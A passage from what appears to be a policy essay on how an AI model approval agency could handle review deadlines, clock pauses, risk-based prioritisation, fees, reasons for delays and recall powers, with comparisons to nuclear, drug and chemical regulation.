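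If the clock starts only on a complete file, a developer can't use up the 60 days by leaving out documents. The approval of the American company NuScale's reactor design shows how much back-and-forth a review can involve. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) puts the total at $500 million and 4,000 requests for information, and attributes this more to formal exchanges between the company and its regulator than to slow work inside the agency. A published list of required tests would avoid some of these exchanges, but it would need frequent updates because time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at METR's doubling rate. An agency that could add tests freely could also declare almost any file incomplete.

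Limits on pauses matter as much as the default. If the agency may stop the clock for 40 days, a review that ends on day 100 is on time, and all five rules in the scenario produce the same 40-day delay. A cap of, say, ten days would prevent that. But a developer could wait until the agency had used its ten days and then answer slowly. The cap should therefore cover only the time a developer reasonably needs to answer, and any days the developer takes beyond an agreed date should not count towards the 60-day limit.

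An agency can also reduce harm by reviewing models in order of risk. If it has two overdue models and one team, it should probably finish the one whose developer plans to publish the weights, because it could still recall the other after release. Ranking models by danger is harder, since the evaluation is meant to measure that danger, and it gives officials room for favoritism. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that an AI approval agency would be likely to punish companies that politicians disliked. A simple published test, such as whether the weights will be public, leaves less room for favoritism than a secret risk score. Low-priority models would still need a maximum wait, or newer submissions could keep moving ahead of them.

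Fees tied to workload would let the agency's budget grow with the number of models. Ten evaluators working for 100 days would cost about $960,000 at IFP's estimate of staff costs. A large developer could easily pay that, but a university lab might not be able to, so the law could base fees on revenue. Keeping the agency from becoming dependent on the companies it reviews is harder. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fees itself and guaranteeing a minimum budget for years when few models arrive. Even then, the agency could not use a fee paid on day 1 to hire and train a biologist by day 60.

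Written reasons for an extension would show whether the agency was waiting for a particular test or had a backlog. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, but thinks the informal reviews of 2026 were worse in some ways because officials did not have to publish their reasoning or allow an appeal. Agencies could avoid a duty to give reasons by getting developers to agree to a pause, as EPA does with chemical companies. An AI law should require the same explanation for an agreed delay as for one the agency imposes.

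Recall powers make automatic release less dangerous, and they put more pressure on developers than fines do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that rich technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug until regulators approve it. A recall likewise stops sales. But somebody first has to discover that the model is dangerous, and regulators tend to be weaker at monitoring products after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A developer with a model already on sale would have just as little reason to hurry. The law could make the developer's permission to sell the model expire if it hadn't supplied the remaining evidence by a fixed date, perhaps day 150.
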